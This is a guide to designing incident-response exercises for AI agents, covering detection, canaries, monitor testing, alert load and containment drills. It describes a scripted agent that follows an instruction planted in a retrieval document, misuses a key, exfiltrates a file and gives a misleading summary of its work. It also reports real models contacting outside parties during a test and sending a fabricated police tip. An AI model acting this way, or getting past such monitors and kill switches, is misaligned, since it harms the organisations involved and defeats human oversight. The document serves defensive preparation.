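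CYGNVS recommends realistic obstacles such as time pressure and failing tools. Jones sometimes combines a cyberattack with a storm, because an attacker would choose the moment when a utility is weakest. Foard warns that the systems people use to coordinate may be unavailable. In an AI incident, the assistant that responders use to read logs might also refuse to help, as commercial models did when Hugging Face was investigating its breach. One or two obstacles are enough, because a team that fails when facing six learns little about how to handle any one of them.

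Scenarios should include false signals because real alert queues are full of them. If every signal in an exercise is genuine, the best strategy is to escalate everything, and a team that took this habit back to work would soon have more alarms than it could handle. False signals also allow a team to make the mistake of shutting down a healthy service on weak evidence. Each false signal must be fair, with a harmless explanation that participants can find if they check.

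Ambiguous signals test whether staff can act before they know the cause. On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff correctly traced an alert to a security test and let the test continue. Planners should keep such an alert ambiguous, because making it more alarming would make the right answer clear and remove the difficulty those staff faced.

### A model exercise with a coding agent

The functional exercise below runs from 09:00 to 16:00 in a replica of the company's systems. The participants are an on-call engineer, two security analysts, a code reviewer, the help desk and the manager responsible for the billing software, with a lawyer and a press officer available by phone.

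The hidden story begins the evening before. Somebody uses a former contractor's account, which the company forgot to close, to add a passage to a deployment guide in the retrieval store. At 02:00 the agent starts work on a rounding error in invoices. It reads the guide and follows the planted passage. By 04:00 it has:

- read a service key it does not need, and used it on the build server
- altered the build settings and proposed a change to the payment code
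- tried to reach an unknown internet address, which the network gateway blocked
- uploaded a settings file to a supplier's test server.

A software error also restarts the harness during the night, leaving an eleven-minute gap in its log that looks like tampering.

Controllers reveal these events through ten planted signals. Minute 0 is 09:00.

| Minute | What participants see | Expected first action | Watched until minute |
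|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Review queue: the agent has proposed a change to payment code that its task does not mention | Reviewer blocks the change and asks who requested it | 240 |
| 15 | Key-store log: the agent's account read a service key overnight | Analyst withdraws the key and looks for uses of it | 255 |
| 30 | Network alert: the gateway blocked a connection from the agent's machine to an unknown address | Engineer stops the agent | 270 |
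| 50 | Help-desk request: a developer's tests fail because the build settings have changed | Help desk tells the security analysts | 290 |
| 70 | Sign-in log: someone or something used the service key on the build server | Engineer isolates the build server | 310 |
| 90 | The agent's own summary of its night's work mentions only the invoice error | Analyst compares the summary with other logs | 330 |
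| 110 | Log check: eleven minutes are missing from the harness log | Analyst saves the remaining logs and looks for other copies | 350 |
| 130 | Retrieval log: the agent read the deployment guide just before it left its task | Staff isolate the guide and list other agents that have read it | 370 |
| 155 | Edit history: a former contractor's account changed the guide the evening before | Analyst closes the account and checks its other edits | 395 |
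| 180 | Telephone call: a "supplier" has found the company's settings file on its test server | Manager confirms the facts and begins notification | 420 |

Observers watch each signal for 240 minutes after it appears and record when somebody first recognises what it means, or that nobody did. The last observation period ends at minute 420, when the exercise closes.

All ten signals describe overnight events, and they arrive late because logs come in batches and people call in the morning. Controllers can therefore deliver every signal even if the team stops the agent at minute 5. The agent also repeats a harmless out-of-scope action in the replica every ten minutes until someone actually cuts it off, which tests whether the team can stop it.

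This "agent" is a script that replays recorded actions, so every team faces the same incident, but the script cannot react to what the responders do. A company that wants to know how its real agent responds to losing access to a tool has to test that separately.

The exercise also contains three false signals, which do not count among the ten:

- At minute 40, someone signs in from abroad. It is an employee on holiday.
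- At minute 85, agent activity surges because of a load test that a manager approved last week.
- At minute 140, an anonymous message claims that the company's customer data is for sale. No data is missing.

The company's chat service also goes down from minute 60 to minute 90.

At minute 120 the controllers ask for a first written report. By then participants have seen seven of the signals, which fit three explanations equally well: an intruder took over the agent's account, somebody planted an instruction for the agent to read, or the agent went beyond its task without outside influence. The retrieval log would help, but it belongs to the outside company that hosts the document store. A controller plays that company and releases the log at minute 130, however early the team asks for it. Observers note when the team asks, because asking early is a sign of good work.

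The correct classification at minute 120 is therefore "cause unknown". A team that writes "cyberattack" is guessing, even though it is right. Without knowing the cause, the team can still stop the agent, withdraw its access and save the records. Some doubt remains even after minute 130, because the passage in the guide might be an employee's clumsy note to the company's AI tools. The edit history at minute 155 makes an attack by far the most likely explanation, and the event would then not count as a control incident.

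A company can run the exercise again for another shift with a different ending. The first seven signals stay the same, but the guide is clean, and the records at minutes 130 and 155 show that the agent chose the extra steps by itself to finish its task, which makes the event a control incident. Staff who have heard about the first run from colleagues will confidently reach the wrong conclusion unless they check the evidence.

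### Keeping the exercise harmless

An exercise involving an agent can cause the kind of incident it is meant to rehearse. Anthropic's models reached real organisations during tests in which they had been told they were in an offline simulation. According to TechRadar, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the live internet. Before an exercise starts, somebody who did not build the replica should try to reach outside systems from inside it, even if a partner has confirmed in writing that it is isolated.

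According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the October 2026 key practices advise organisations to assume, when designing controls, that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. That assumption is also sensible for a replica used in an exercise. The replica should have its own accounts, invented customer data and no route to production, and staff should destroy it afterwards.

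Copying production settings into a replica may also copy working keys, so staff should search the copy for real keys before the exercise starts. The engineering guide from 18F, a US government digital-services team, describes a simple drill in which someone adds a file containing a fake service key to the code repository. The team then practises replacing the service's keys in a development setting and removing the fake key from the repository's history. The guide asks people not to use real keys. Controllers should also list every dummy key they plant, so that a colleague who finds one months later doesn't mistake it for a real incident.

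Real outsiders should take part only if they have agreed to. Controllers play the supplier, the regulator and the press, and participants get a telephone list with only the controllers' numbers. Email from the replica should go to a mailbox the controllers own. TechRadar reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and that nobody detected it for 72 days. The same could happen in an exercise if the replica had a working email account.

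The planted document is itself a hazard because responders may paste it into an AI assistant to ask what it means, and any other agent with access to the store may read it. Its instructions should therefore be limited to actions that would be harmless anywhere, such as writing a line to a dummy file. After the exercise, staff have to delete the document from the store, the search index and any backups that might restore it.

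The controllers need a way to stop the exercise that doesn't depend on anything being tested. If the engineer's stop button is part of the test, they cannot rely on it in an emergency. They could cut the replica's power or network connection from a separate system, using an account that doesn't exist in the replica. They should try this and time it before the exercise starts. An agreed phrase that means "this is real" lets anyone report a genuine emergency without others mistaking it for part of the scenario.

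The key practices recommend preparations such as drills, severity scoring and outside auditors. They also recommend that an organisation start a training run, evaluation or deployment only when its leaders are satisfied with the risk. An exercise with a live, capable agent is close enough to an evaluation to need the same approval, whereas a scripted agent carries much less risk.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes advice to test controls with both people and AI systems before relying on them, and to test the monitors in the same way. An AI red team can try far more variations than people could. It may also go beyond its task, so the agencies limit its use to places where it could not harm critical systems. Planners can get the benefit at less risk by letting the AI system search the replica for weaknesses in the weeks before the exercise. A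 planner then scripts one of its findings, so that no autonomous attacker is running during the exercise.

### Published exercises and what they leave out

In June 2024, CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership with private companies, led the four-hour exercise, which brought together more than 50 experts. CISA's list of participants included Amazon Web Services, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir, several AI security firms, the FBI, the NSA and the Departments of Defense and Justice.

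In the scenario for a CISA tabletop exercise, hackers got around a customised AI defence agent in an organisation's email system. The exercise had three modules, according to Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024). Some government participants joined only for the third, so that the companies had to bring newcomers up to date in the middle of an incident. This design is clever because people in a tabletop usually only describe what they would do, but here they had to brief colleagues who did not know the facts.

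Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* reported that, according to Clayton Romans of the JCDC, the exercise helped CISA learn whom to contact at each company and the companies learn whom to contact in government. This result is modest but practical, because a telephone number is hard to find during an emergency.

The second exercise, also in 2024, was set in the financial sector. Scale AI hosted it at its San Francisco headquarters and reported that more than 90 experts from government, finance, technology and AI companies attended. This time CISA also invited critical infrastructure operators that were building AI into their systems, and used the event to test a draft of its playbook.

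CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* gives the objectives of both events, which amount to four questions for discussion:

- What information could organisations share about a cyber incident that involves an AI system?
- How would companies respond to an AI incident that unfolds in several stages?
- Where do the response plans of government and industry need improvement?
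- What does each side need from the other, and what should come first?

No participant could fail an exercise with these objectives, because none of them sets a standard. That was reasonable for a first meeting of so many organisations, but four hours of discussion could not establish whether anyone would have noticed the attack on the email system or could have shut down the defence agent. The first scenario also had a human attacker, so it gave no practice with an agent that oversteps on its own. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's 2026 workshop discussed tabletop exercises on agent failures, and MeriTalk reports that NIST may hold some with a new community of practitioners. Workshop participants also heard warnings that such failures may unfold faster than people can react. A tabletop is poorly suited to testing whether people can react in time, because the facilitator waits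 until everyone has finished speaking.

In-Q-Tel's 60-minute role-play starts with a system failure that no attacker caused. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes a version in which a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detection tool that officials are using to judge whether a video with grave geopolitical consequences is genuine. There is no malware to remove, so the players have to decide, under time pressure, how far to trust the tool.

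Some evidence supports Brennen's choice of an accident. An analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 found that 95% were unintentional. This figure is a weak guide to the present because it predates today's agents and excludes attacks that nobody discovered or published. But it suggests that an organisation that rehearses only attacks is missing a large part of the problem.

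She also points out that it can take weeks to find out why an AI system failed, and recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan to follow in the meantime. An hour of role-play can show whether such a plan exists and whether managers agree about it, but not whether the organisation could run for three weeks without the deepfake detector.

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) propose that the US government fund regular attempts to tamper with leading AI models. These attempts would test much more than discussion can. As a precedent, they cite Eligible Receiver 97, a classified 1997 Defense Department exercise. An NSA red team, limited to public tools and commercially available equipment, staged mock attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure and showed that the defences were inadequate. Banerjee and Aarne credit those findings with prompting the creation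 of what later became US Cyber Command.

Two kinds of team would share the work, because few people are expert in both breaking into networks and corrupting models. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to reach training data, computing clusters and development systems. Private security firms would be given some level of access at the start and try to degrade a model or plant hidden behaviour in it. A pilot would involve one or two volunteer companies, and two or three more would join in the second year. From the third year, participation could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts or critical-infrastructure status.

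The firms attacking models would work on isolated clusters and replica training systems, since an attack on a real training run could ruin the model and waste millions of dollars of computing. Banerjee and Aarne say they do not know whether a replica is realistic enough. They also do not know how to test the poisoning of a model's earliest training data, because later training may remove the effect.

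Their approach to difficulty would also suit other exercises. In the first round, the attackers get full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time. They lose some of these advantages in each later round, until the defenders can reliably detect and block the attack. The organisers then know roughly how much protection a company needs, which they could not learn from a single pass or fail.

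Splitting the exercise makes it feasible but doesn't test whether staff can connect the two halves. A company might do well against each team and still fail to link a stolen password in March with a strange training result in April. The proposal also deals mainly with preventing and detecting tampering, so it would give staff little practice in deciding which copy of a model to trust afterwards, or in telling customers that they have been using a corrupted one.

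An attack on working systems tests whether the security team notices an intrusion, which a tabletop exercise does not, because the facilitator opens by telling the team about it. In CISA's 2026 red-team tests of two critical-infrastructure organisations, one failed to catch the attackers. Bennet reports that they broke into several workstations there, gained wider privileges and moved on to other systems without the security team ever raising an alarm.

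## Testing detection

The organisation that missed CISA's simulated attackers had received alerts about them. Staff looked at some of the alerts, but nobody concluded that an intrusion was under way. If managers had counted alerts, they would have believed that detection worked. An exercise should therefore count an incident as detected only when a person recognises that an event needs a response. This also applies when software stops an agent automatically, because somebody still has to find out whether other agents did the same thing.

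### From event to declared incident

A signal normally goes through six steps between the event and the response. The table shows these steps for one signal from the model exercise, in which the coding agent's account read a service key overnight.

| Step | What has to happen | How the signal can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The key store logs the read | It logs only failed attempts |
| Alert | A rule picks out the read as unusual | The rule covers only human users |
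| Read | An analyst opens the alert and understands it | Hundreds of other alerts are waiting |
| Connect | The analyst links it to the sign-in on the build server | Another team watches the build server |
| Escalate | The analyst tells someone who can declare an incident | Nobody knows who is responsible for the agent |
| Declare | That person declares an incident and starts the response | They wait until they know the cause |

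Some signals do not go through every detection step. A supplier's telephone call needs no log entry or alert rule, and one very alarming alert may justify declaring an incident on its own.

The controllers know what happened and when, so they can trace each signal afterwards. They check the raw log for the event, then the alert queue, the record of who opened the alert, the staff's messages and the time of the declaration. The signal was lost just after the last step that left a trace. Each step needs a different repair. Hiring analysts doesn't help if the key store never logged the read, and better logging only produces more unread alerts if nobody has time to open them. An alert's history may show that an analyst closed it but not why, so observers should ask the analyst the same day.

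If a signal is lost early, the later steps go untested. Controllers can avoid this by reinserting the signal at a later step. For example, if no rule has flagged the key read after an hour, they record the miss and add an alert to the queue by hand.

### CISA's two red-team assessments

CISA ran the two tests at the same time, at the organisations' request, and published its advisory on them on 25 August 2026. The results show how alerts get lost, but they are not direct evidence of how well anyone monitors AI agents, because the targets were conventional infrastructure (workstations, business systems and cloud accounts).

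At the government organisation, which CISA calls Organization A, the red team sent phishing emails from a trusted internal address and took over four workstations. According to Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, the security team received low- and medium-severity alerts about this activity but did not respond. The team had also received thousands of false alarms, some rated more severe than the real alerts, so an analyst who started with the most severe would have reached the real ones late.

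Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, reports that staff reviewed some of the alerts the red team had set off but marked the activity as a false positive because they could not work out who owned the system concerned or what it was for. The first two steps had worked, and the process failed at the third, when staff misread the alerts. The organisation had several security teams with different monitoring tools, and none could see what the others saw. It also had no written escalation procedure, so the alerts might have gone no further even if staff had read them correctly.

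CISA's team knew that nobody had noticed because it was reading the security staff's email and capturing their screens. A company running its own exercise can learn much the same by checking the alert history and talking to its security staff.

Organization B, a water utility, did far better at the start. Three employees clicked on a malicious link, and analysts isolated their workstations after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. The red team then continued from a machine the utility provided. Defenders detected it again at a computer bordering the plant's control network. In the cloud, however, their alerts came only after the red team had access, and it could open every employee's mailbox. The headline of Starks's article gives the water sector a passing grade, while Paganini stresses that both organisations lost full control of their networks. Both descriptions are fair, because the utility detected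 intrusions well on workstations but late in the cloud, a difference that a single grade for detection would hide.

WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) credits the better result to staff who knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act, rather than to a bigger budget. Crystal Morin of the security firm Sysdig also says in IT Pro's *The perfect SOC* that the gap "had nothing to do with tools or maturity". That is a strong conclusion to draw from two organisations. The attacks also weren't quite equivalent, since employees have more reason to trust an email from an internal address. But the alert that staff closed because they couldn't identify the system's owner is good evidence that missing information can make a working tool ineffective.

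The same thing could easily happen with AI agents, which may share service accounts or hand work to other agents. SC Media proposes a test that works well as a drill. Staff pick any credential an agent is using and try to trace it, within two minutes, back through any other agents to the person who first authorised the work. If they can't, an analyst who receives an alert about that agent at night will not know whom to ring.

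### What staff can observe at each layer

The table covers the four layers that the October 2026 key practices name, plus identity, which TechRadar's critic wants added. Each layer can provide AI-specific signals.

| Layer | What staff can observe | Example of an AI-specific signal |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Inputs, outputs and sometimes written reasoning | A support agent that used to grant one refund in fifty now grants one in five |
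| Harness | Tool calls and their settings | An agent with the task of reading invoices calls the payment tool |
| Host | Programs and files on the agent's computer | A program that the agent started is still running after its task has ended |
| Network | Connections and the amount of data leaving | The agent's computer contacts an outside AI model that the company doesn't use |
| Identity | Sign-ins, keys and permissions | The agent's key is in use on a machine where the agent doesn't run |

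None of these signals proves that anything is wrong. The refund rate, for example, might have changed because a product was faulty. Staff learn more by combining signals from different layers, so an exercise should include at least one event that looks harmless at any single layer. For instance, an agent's payment call might be within its permissions, and only the text of its task would show that nobody had asked for a payment.

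Sources disagree about how far detection can rely on records of a model's reasoning. Participants in NIST's workshop made "reasoning-layer telemetry" a technical priority, according to ExecutiveGov, because conventional monitoring may miss changes in a model's behaviour. SC Media objects that most AI systems in business use do not expose their internal reasoning, so a plan that depends on it requires records nobody can collect. It recommends a "decision trace" instead, which lists what the agent had available at each step, what it chose and what came back. The two positions suit different organisations, because a laboratory that runs its own model can usually read the reasoning text, while a company that rents one may get only a summary of uncertain accuracy. Planners should find out which records their company receives before they write an inject that relies on them.

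A company that rents an agent may have better evidence at the identity layer. TechRadar points out that the vendor holds the agent's trajectory, but the customer holds the audit logs of its own sign-in system, cloud services and code repositories. The customer can use these logs to learn what each agent normally does and set alerts for departures from it.

SC Media also warns that a separate monitoring system for agents would become "a second console nobody watches", and recommends sending tool calls and other agent events to the tools analysts already use. It also advises companies to keep a register of each agent's expected behaviour. It says few have one and suggests starting with a hand-kept list of the agents that touch the most consequential work. An exercise can test both recommendations by triggering a harness alert and checking whether it reaches the normal queue with the name of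 the agent's owner attached.

### Scope, logs, canaries and monitors

The agencies advise operators to define each agent's security boundary and permitted actions. Software can recognise an out-of-scope tool call only if someone has written the scope in a form it can compare with the call. For example, "may read the billing code, may propose changes to it, may not read service keys" is specific enough, while "Fix billing bugs" is too vague. No list will cover everything, and breaking an implicit limit also counts as a control incident under the agencies' definition. A scenario should therefore include one action that no written rule forbids but that a sensible colleague would question, such as the agent emailing a customer under an employee's name.

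Agents should also have no access to the logs and monitoring processes that cover them. A simple test is to sign in to a replica with the agent's account and try to change or delete a log entry. The attempt should fail and raise an alert, because an agent has no ordinary reason to try. The log of the system that receives the agent's request is also useful, because the agent doesn't write it.

Another practice, The Vanguard USA reports, is to place canaries in an agent's environment. A canary is a decoy, such as a fake key, an unused account or a file with a tempting name, that no legitimate task requires. Any use of it suggests that an agent has gained access outside its bounds. Canaries produce few false alarms because analysts only have to determine who or what touched the decoy, not whether the behaviour is unusual.

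A canary file, which triggers an alert when opened, is best placed just outside the area an agent is allowed to access, where the agent would end up if a permission failed. A canary in the agent's working folder will flag agents that are only being thorough, and an agent may never reach one on a remote server. Backup programs and security scanners open files indiscriminately, so staff have to exclude them from the alert without excluding the agents' accounts by mistake. An untouched canary is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because an agent can cause serious harm without opening it.

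To test a canary, a controller triggers it from a test account and times how long it takes someone to recognise what the alert means. Companies often install canaries and forget them, and a year later the alert may go to the mailbox of an employee who has left.

The monitors need testing as well. The agencies advise treating the outputs a monitor reads as possible attacks on it, since a capable agent may try to evade monitoring. Monitors can also fail by accident. A software update can cut off a log feed, for example, and staff may take the lack of alerts to mean that nothing is wrong. Controllers can test for this by switching off one feed in a replica and timing how long staff take to notice. The agencies recommend a shutdown policy for monitor outages, but staff can't follow it if they don't know about the outage.

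### Announced tests, unannounced tests and replay

In an announced test, staff know when to look. This makes it suitable for training and for checking that people can read the alerts and use the tools, but it is weak evidence of whether they would notice an incident on an ordinary day. Even a hint can change the result. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a 2024 assessment in which the organisation detected much of the red team's activity on its Linux machines only after CISA had told it, through other channels, about the vulnerability the team had used to get in.

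An unannounced test measures whether people notice an attack without help. In CISA's SILENTSHIELD programme, the red team first runs a long simulated attack without telling the defenders. It measures how long it can stay in the network, then works openly with the defenders on the weaknesses it found. The secret part has to come first because staff cannot forget what they have learned.

For an AI system, the least risky version runs a scripted agent in an isolated replica and sends the resulting alerts to the real queue. A few insiders, whom CISA calls "trusted agents" (the term is unrelated to AI), must know about the test. They must be able to step in before the team calls the police or closes a service that customers need. They should not confirm that it is a test until the team has escalated, because an analyst who is told so will close the alert and leave the remaining steps untested.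 They also compare incoming alerts with the script so that no one mistakes a real incident that day for part of the exercise.

If unannounced tests are too frequent, staff learn that strange alerts are usually tests. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to an evaluation and let the evaluation continue. A security team that tests itself every week could start responding to alerts the same way.

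In a replay, staff feed the records of an earlier incident through their current monitors. OpenAI did this after the Hugging Face breach. CyberScoop quotes the company as saying that its automatic review system would have flagged the set of agents' runs it was tested on. Replay is harmless, repeatable and takes few resources, so a team can do it after every change to a monitor. It can also show that a change meant to reduce false alarms has made the monitor miss an incident it used to catch.

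A replay usually covers only the first two steps on the way to a declared incident. A monitor that flagged every run would also pass, so the replay also needs ordinary runs from the same period, and the result should include how many of those the monitor flagged. Even then, detecting a known incident is weak evidence that the monitor would detect a new one.

### Alert load

Suppose that a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day, of which 10 are truly harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. These sound like good figures, but they produce the following alerts:

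- true alerts: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- false alerts: 99,990 × 0.01 = about 1,000.

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. An analyst could open a hundred in a row without finding a harmful run, and would reasonably expect the next one to be false too. The remaining harmful run produces no alert, so employing more analysts would not help find it. It has to be found through a canary, another layer or a complaint.

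If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the day's 1,009 alerts need about 168 hours of work, or 21 eight-hour shifts if analysts did nothing else. Analysts spend 68% of their day sorting alerts and gathering data by hand, according to the security vendor ExtraHop, cited by IT Pro. At that rate the company needs about 31 analysts on duty every day, or more than 40 on the payroll to give each of them two days off a week. Few companies would pay for this, so most alerts would be checked briefly or not at all.

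Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% would add one true alert a day and barely change the workload. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce false alerts from about 1,000 a day to about 100, and roughly one alert in twelve would then be real. A second check can have a similar effect. If it keeps 90% of the true alerts and removes 95% of the false ones, analysts lose nearly one true alert a day and receive about 8 true and 50 false ones. This calculation assumes that the two checks make different mistakes, but two monitors built on the same model may well miss the same things.

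Simple statistical rules also produce false alerts. One of SC Media's sample rules flags an agent whose output exceeds its historical average by more than three standard deviations, a measure of how widely the values normally vary. If output followed a bell curve, about 0.13% of harmless runs would trigger the rule, producing around 135 false alerts a day from this rule alone. Real output tends to have more extreme values than a bell curve, so the number would probably be higher.

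The ten harmful runs may also come from a single incident, in which case staff would need to recognise only one of the nine true alerts to start an investigation. A team with time to check only 100 of the 1,009 alerts, chosen at random, would have about a 61% chance of opening at least one of the nine. Grouping alerts by agent, task or credential before anyone reads them should improve those odds.

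OpenAI has reported a much lighter review load from a system that uses GPT-5.4 to monitor its internal coding agents. According to AI News, the system reviewed tens of millions of trajectories in about five months and sent roughly 1,000 conversations with moderate-severity alerts to human reviewers, or about seven a day. Many of these came from the company's own red-teaming, and none reached the highest severity level. A 1% false-alarm rate would have produced hundreds of thousands of alerts, so a large operation can evidently keep the number manageable. But the figures are OpenAI's own, and a low number of alerts doesn't show how many harmful runs the monitor missed. AI News also reports that the system was better than employees at finding problems, but both may have missed some of the same ones.

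Most exercises give staff a far easier queue. The model exercise has ten true signals and three false ones, so more than three-quarters of the signals participants investigate are real. This ratio is reasonable for practising diagnosis, but it cannot show whether an analyst would have picked those ten out of a normal day's alerts. At the ratio in the calculation, ten true signals would come with about 1,100 false ones.

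Controllers can reuse old alerts that staff have already investigated and found harmless, rather than invent new ones, if they remove any personal data and change the dates. A separate drill could give one analyst 200 of these alerts and two true ones over a normal shift, without saying how many are real. Observers count both the true alerts the analyst missed and the harmless ones the analyst escalated, because it is easy to do well on either count alone. Some batches should contain no true alerts, because a company with only a few agents may go for months without one.

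## Testing containment

Once someone recognises that an agent is out of bounds, the team has to decide how much to stop. Stopping too little leaves the agent with other ways to act, while stopping too much cuts off customers the incident had not affected. An exercise can test whether a measure works and whether a narrower one would have been enough.

### From one run to the whole service

| Measure | What it stops | What can survive it | Cost to users |
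|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one run | The agent's next step | Jobs it has already queued, programs it started, its keys | One unfinished task |
| Stop similar agents | The same fault in other runs | Agents that nobody thought to list | Delays to every task in progress |
| Revoke credentials | Access through those accounts and keys | Tokens that work until they expire, keys the agent copied or created | Faults in other software that shares the credential |
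| Block network access | Contact with outside systems | Harm inside the network, jobs already with outside services | No web search, payments or other connected services |
| Disable a tool or feature | One kind of action by every agent | The same action through another tool | Everyone loses that function |
| Roll back the model | Behaviour that only the newer version has | Planted documents, saved memory, stolen keys, older faults | Weaker answers, and faults in software built for the newer version |
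| Shut down the service | All new work by the AI system | Copies running elsewhere, queued jobs, changes already made | Everyone loses the service |

The order is only rough. Revoking a key that forty programs share can do more damage than switching off a little-used tool. A broader measure also may not include the narrower ones, since a company can shut down its whole AI service and leave a stolen key working. Most incidents therefore need a combination of measures. For the coding agent in the model exercise, staff would have to stop the run, withdraw the service key, isolate the build server and remove the planted guide from the retrieval store.

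Some vendors sell such combinations as a "kill switch". According to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*, an administrator can use CrowdStrike's version to stop an agent, keep it from relaunching on the same machine and block it from the company network. Those steps don't include withdrawing the agent's credentials, so a buyer should test that separately.

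### An agent killed at 10:02

At 09:58 an analyst notices that the company's purchasing agent is placing orders nobody asked for. At 10:00 the agent signs in to a supplier's ordering system and receives an access token, a string of characters that the system accepts in place of a password until it expires at 11:00. The agent passes a copy to a sub-agent it had started on another machine to compare prices. At 10:02 an engineer kills the agent's process, and the dashboard shows it as stopped. But at 10:40 the sub-agent places an order, and the ordering system accepts it because the token hasn't expired.

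An agent acting at the average rate of the Hugging Face breach could take nearly 160 more actions in the 58 minutes after the kill. The time to contain is therefore 62 minutes, from recognition at 09:58 to the token's expiry at 11:00. If the company stops its clock at the kill, at 10:02, it records only four minutes. Even 62 minutes is an underestimate if the agent also holds a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens.

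Revoking a token may not block its use immediately. Many systems check only a token's signature and expiry time, not whether the issuer has revoked it. Others check for revocation but reuse the result for a while. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *Incident Response for Credential Ecosystems* points out that systems refresh these stored results at different times, so some may accept a credential that others already reject. It proposes measuring how long a revocation takes to reach all of them.

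Suppose the engineer asks the supplier to close the agent's account, the supplier does so at 10:09, and its ordering system rechecks accounts every ten minutes. The agent could still place an order as late as 10:19, so the time to contain is 21 minutes. The supplier could instead replace the key it uses to sign all its tokens. This would end the agent's access as soon as every system had the new key, but it would also sign out every other customer.

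Issuing shorter-lived tokens before an incident limits how long an agent can keep its access. A five-minute token leaves at most five minutes of access, provided the agent cannot renew it. However, agents then have to renew constantly, and a short failure of the sign-in service stops them all. According to ExecutiveGov, the October 2026 practices refer to a separate report by CISA and NIST on protecting identity tokens.

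### The stand-down drill

A stand-down drill would catch the mistake at 10:02. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* defines the drill as a test of whether an agent ordered to stop has lost its system access and stopped all activity. An agent's reply that it has stopped is not proof if it can still use its tools. The article argues that organisations should give agents no system access until they are sure the agents will stop, especially in national security and critical infrastructure.

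A team can run the drill in a replica as follows:

1. Controllers give the agent an ordinary workload: a running task, a job scheduled for later, a sub-agent, and a credential for each connected system. They keep a private list of all of these.
2. The on-call engineer issues the stop order by the usual route, and an observer notes the time.
3. Staff look for surviving processes in each machine's own list of running programs, not on the agent's dashboard.
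4. They check schedulers, message queues and outgoing mail for jobs that the agent left behind.
5. They look for sub-agents, including any that run under a different account.
6. A controller takes a copy of each of the agent's credentials to another machine and tries a harmless action with it. The receiving system (the one on which the agent would have acted) should refuse, and its log should show the refusal.
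7. Observers keep watching the receiving systems for at least as long as the longest token lasts or the rarest job takes to come round. If the agent had a nightly job, the drill runs overnight.
8. Staff confirm that the other agents and services still work.

The recorded time should be when any receiving system last accepted an action or, if later, when all of them would have begun refusing one. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, who criticized the October practices, warns in TechRadar that an incident can also leave behind things that are neither processes nor credentials. These include published software packages, notes for other agents and webhooks, which are automatic messages from one system to another. Controllers can plant a harmless webhook and see whether anyone finds it.

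Homeland Security News Wire says the drill must also cover agents that work together. This is harder than repeating the drill for each agent, because the software that hands out work may treat a stopped agent as crashed and start a replacement. In that case, staff have to stop the software from handing out work before they stop the agents. A team that has only practised on single agents may not know where to do this.

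IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the possibility that an agent capable of escaping its bounds could also disable the switch. A drill with an obedient agent or a script cannot rule that out, but a controller can sign in to the replica with the agent's own account and try to turn the switch off. If that works, the switch is within the agent's reach and needs to be moved.

### Containment for different kinds of system

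What staff have to stop also depends on the AI system's design. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an open project of the standards body OASIS, recommends different measures for different designs.

A plain chatbot can do harm mainly through what it writes. CoSAI recommends checking inputs, filtering outputs and lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Lowering it makes answers more predictable, but not necessarily safer. If a poisoned model's most likely answer is harmful, users will see that answer more often at a lower temperature.

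In a system that retrieves documents, harmful content may come from a document, and a filter that examines only users' messages would miss it. CoSAI therefore recommends quarantining the data source and checking what the system retrieves. To test a quarantine, staff ask a question that used to bring up the harmful document and look at the retrieved passages, because the document may remain in the search index after it has gone from the store.

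For an agent with memory, the team has to combine two of CoSAI's entries. For the agent, CoSAI recommends disabling its tools, tightening its authorisation and checking that it has only the permissions it needs. For the memory, CoSAI recommends resetting it, separating users' sessions and purging the conversation history. Disabling the tools first makes sense because the agent causes damage through them. If staff then restart the agent without clearing its memory, it may read the same bad instruction again. Clearing the memory deletes users' saved preferences and unfinished work, and it destroys evidence, so CoSAI advises making forensic copies before containment. There may be no time for that when an agent is in the middle of sending payments, but pausing the agent instead of killing it stops the payments and keeps its working memory for copying.

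CoSAI's list has no entry for a **group of agents**. Its measures for single agents still apply, but agents in a group take each other's output as input, so an agent that staff have reset might receive the planted instruction again from another. Staff need to freeze the whole group and close the channels its members share, such as message boards, folders and credentials, before they clean anything.

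Containment is much easier if the company has kept its groups of agents small. In IT Brew, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises IT teams to list all their agents, divide them into local groups and give each agent workload an identity, so that staff can cut off one part and leave the rest running.

### AWS's containment decision tree

A team that works out how to contain an AI system during an incident can easily make matters worse. Saul (2026), in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, describes Amazon Web Services customers who improvised containment and did more damage than the attacker. Killing an agent corrupted data that other systems relied on, and rolling back a model broke services that depended on it. Saul doesn't give the number of cases, so it is unclear how common this is, but the mechanism is plausible. If an engineer kills an agent halfway through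 updating a thousand customer records, some records will be changed and the rest will not.

He proposes a decision tree for each component of an AI system. It records what the component does for the business, which containment options exist (revoke, roll back, isolate, disable or fall back), the downsides of each option, and who can accept them. Security staff, machine-learning engineers and business managers check the tree together, because no one group knows all the answers.

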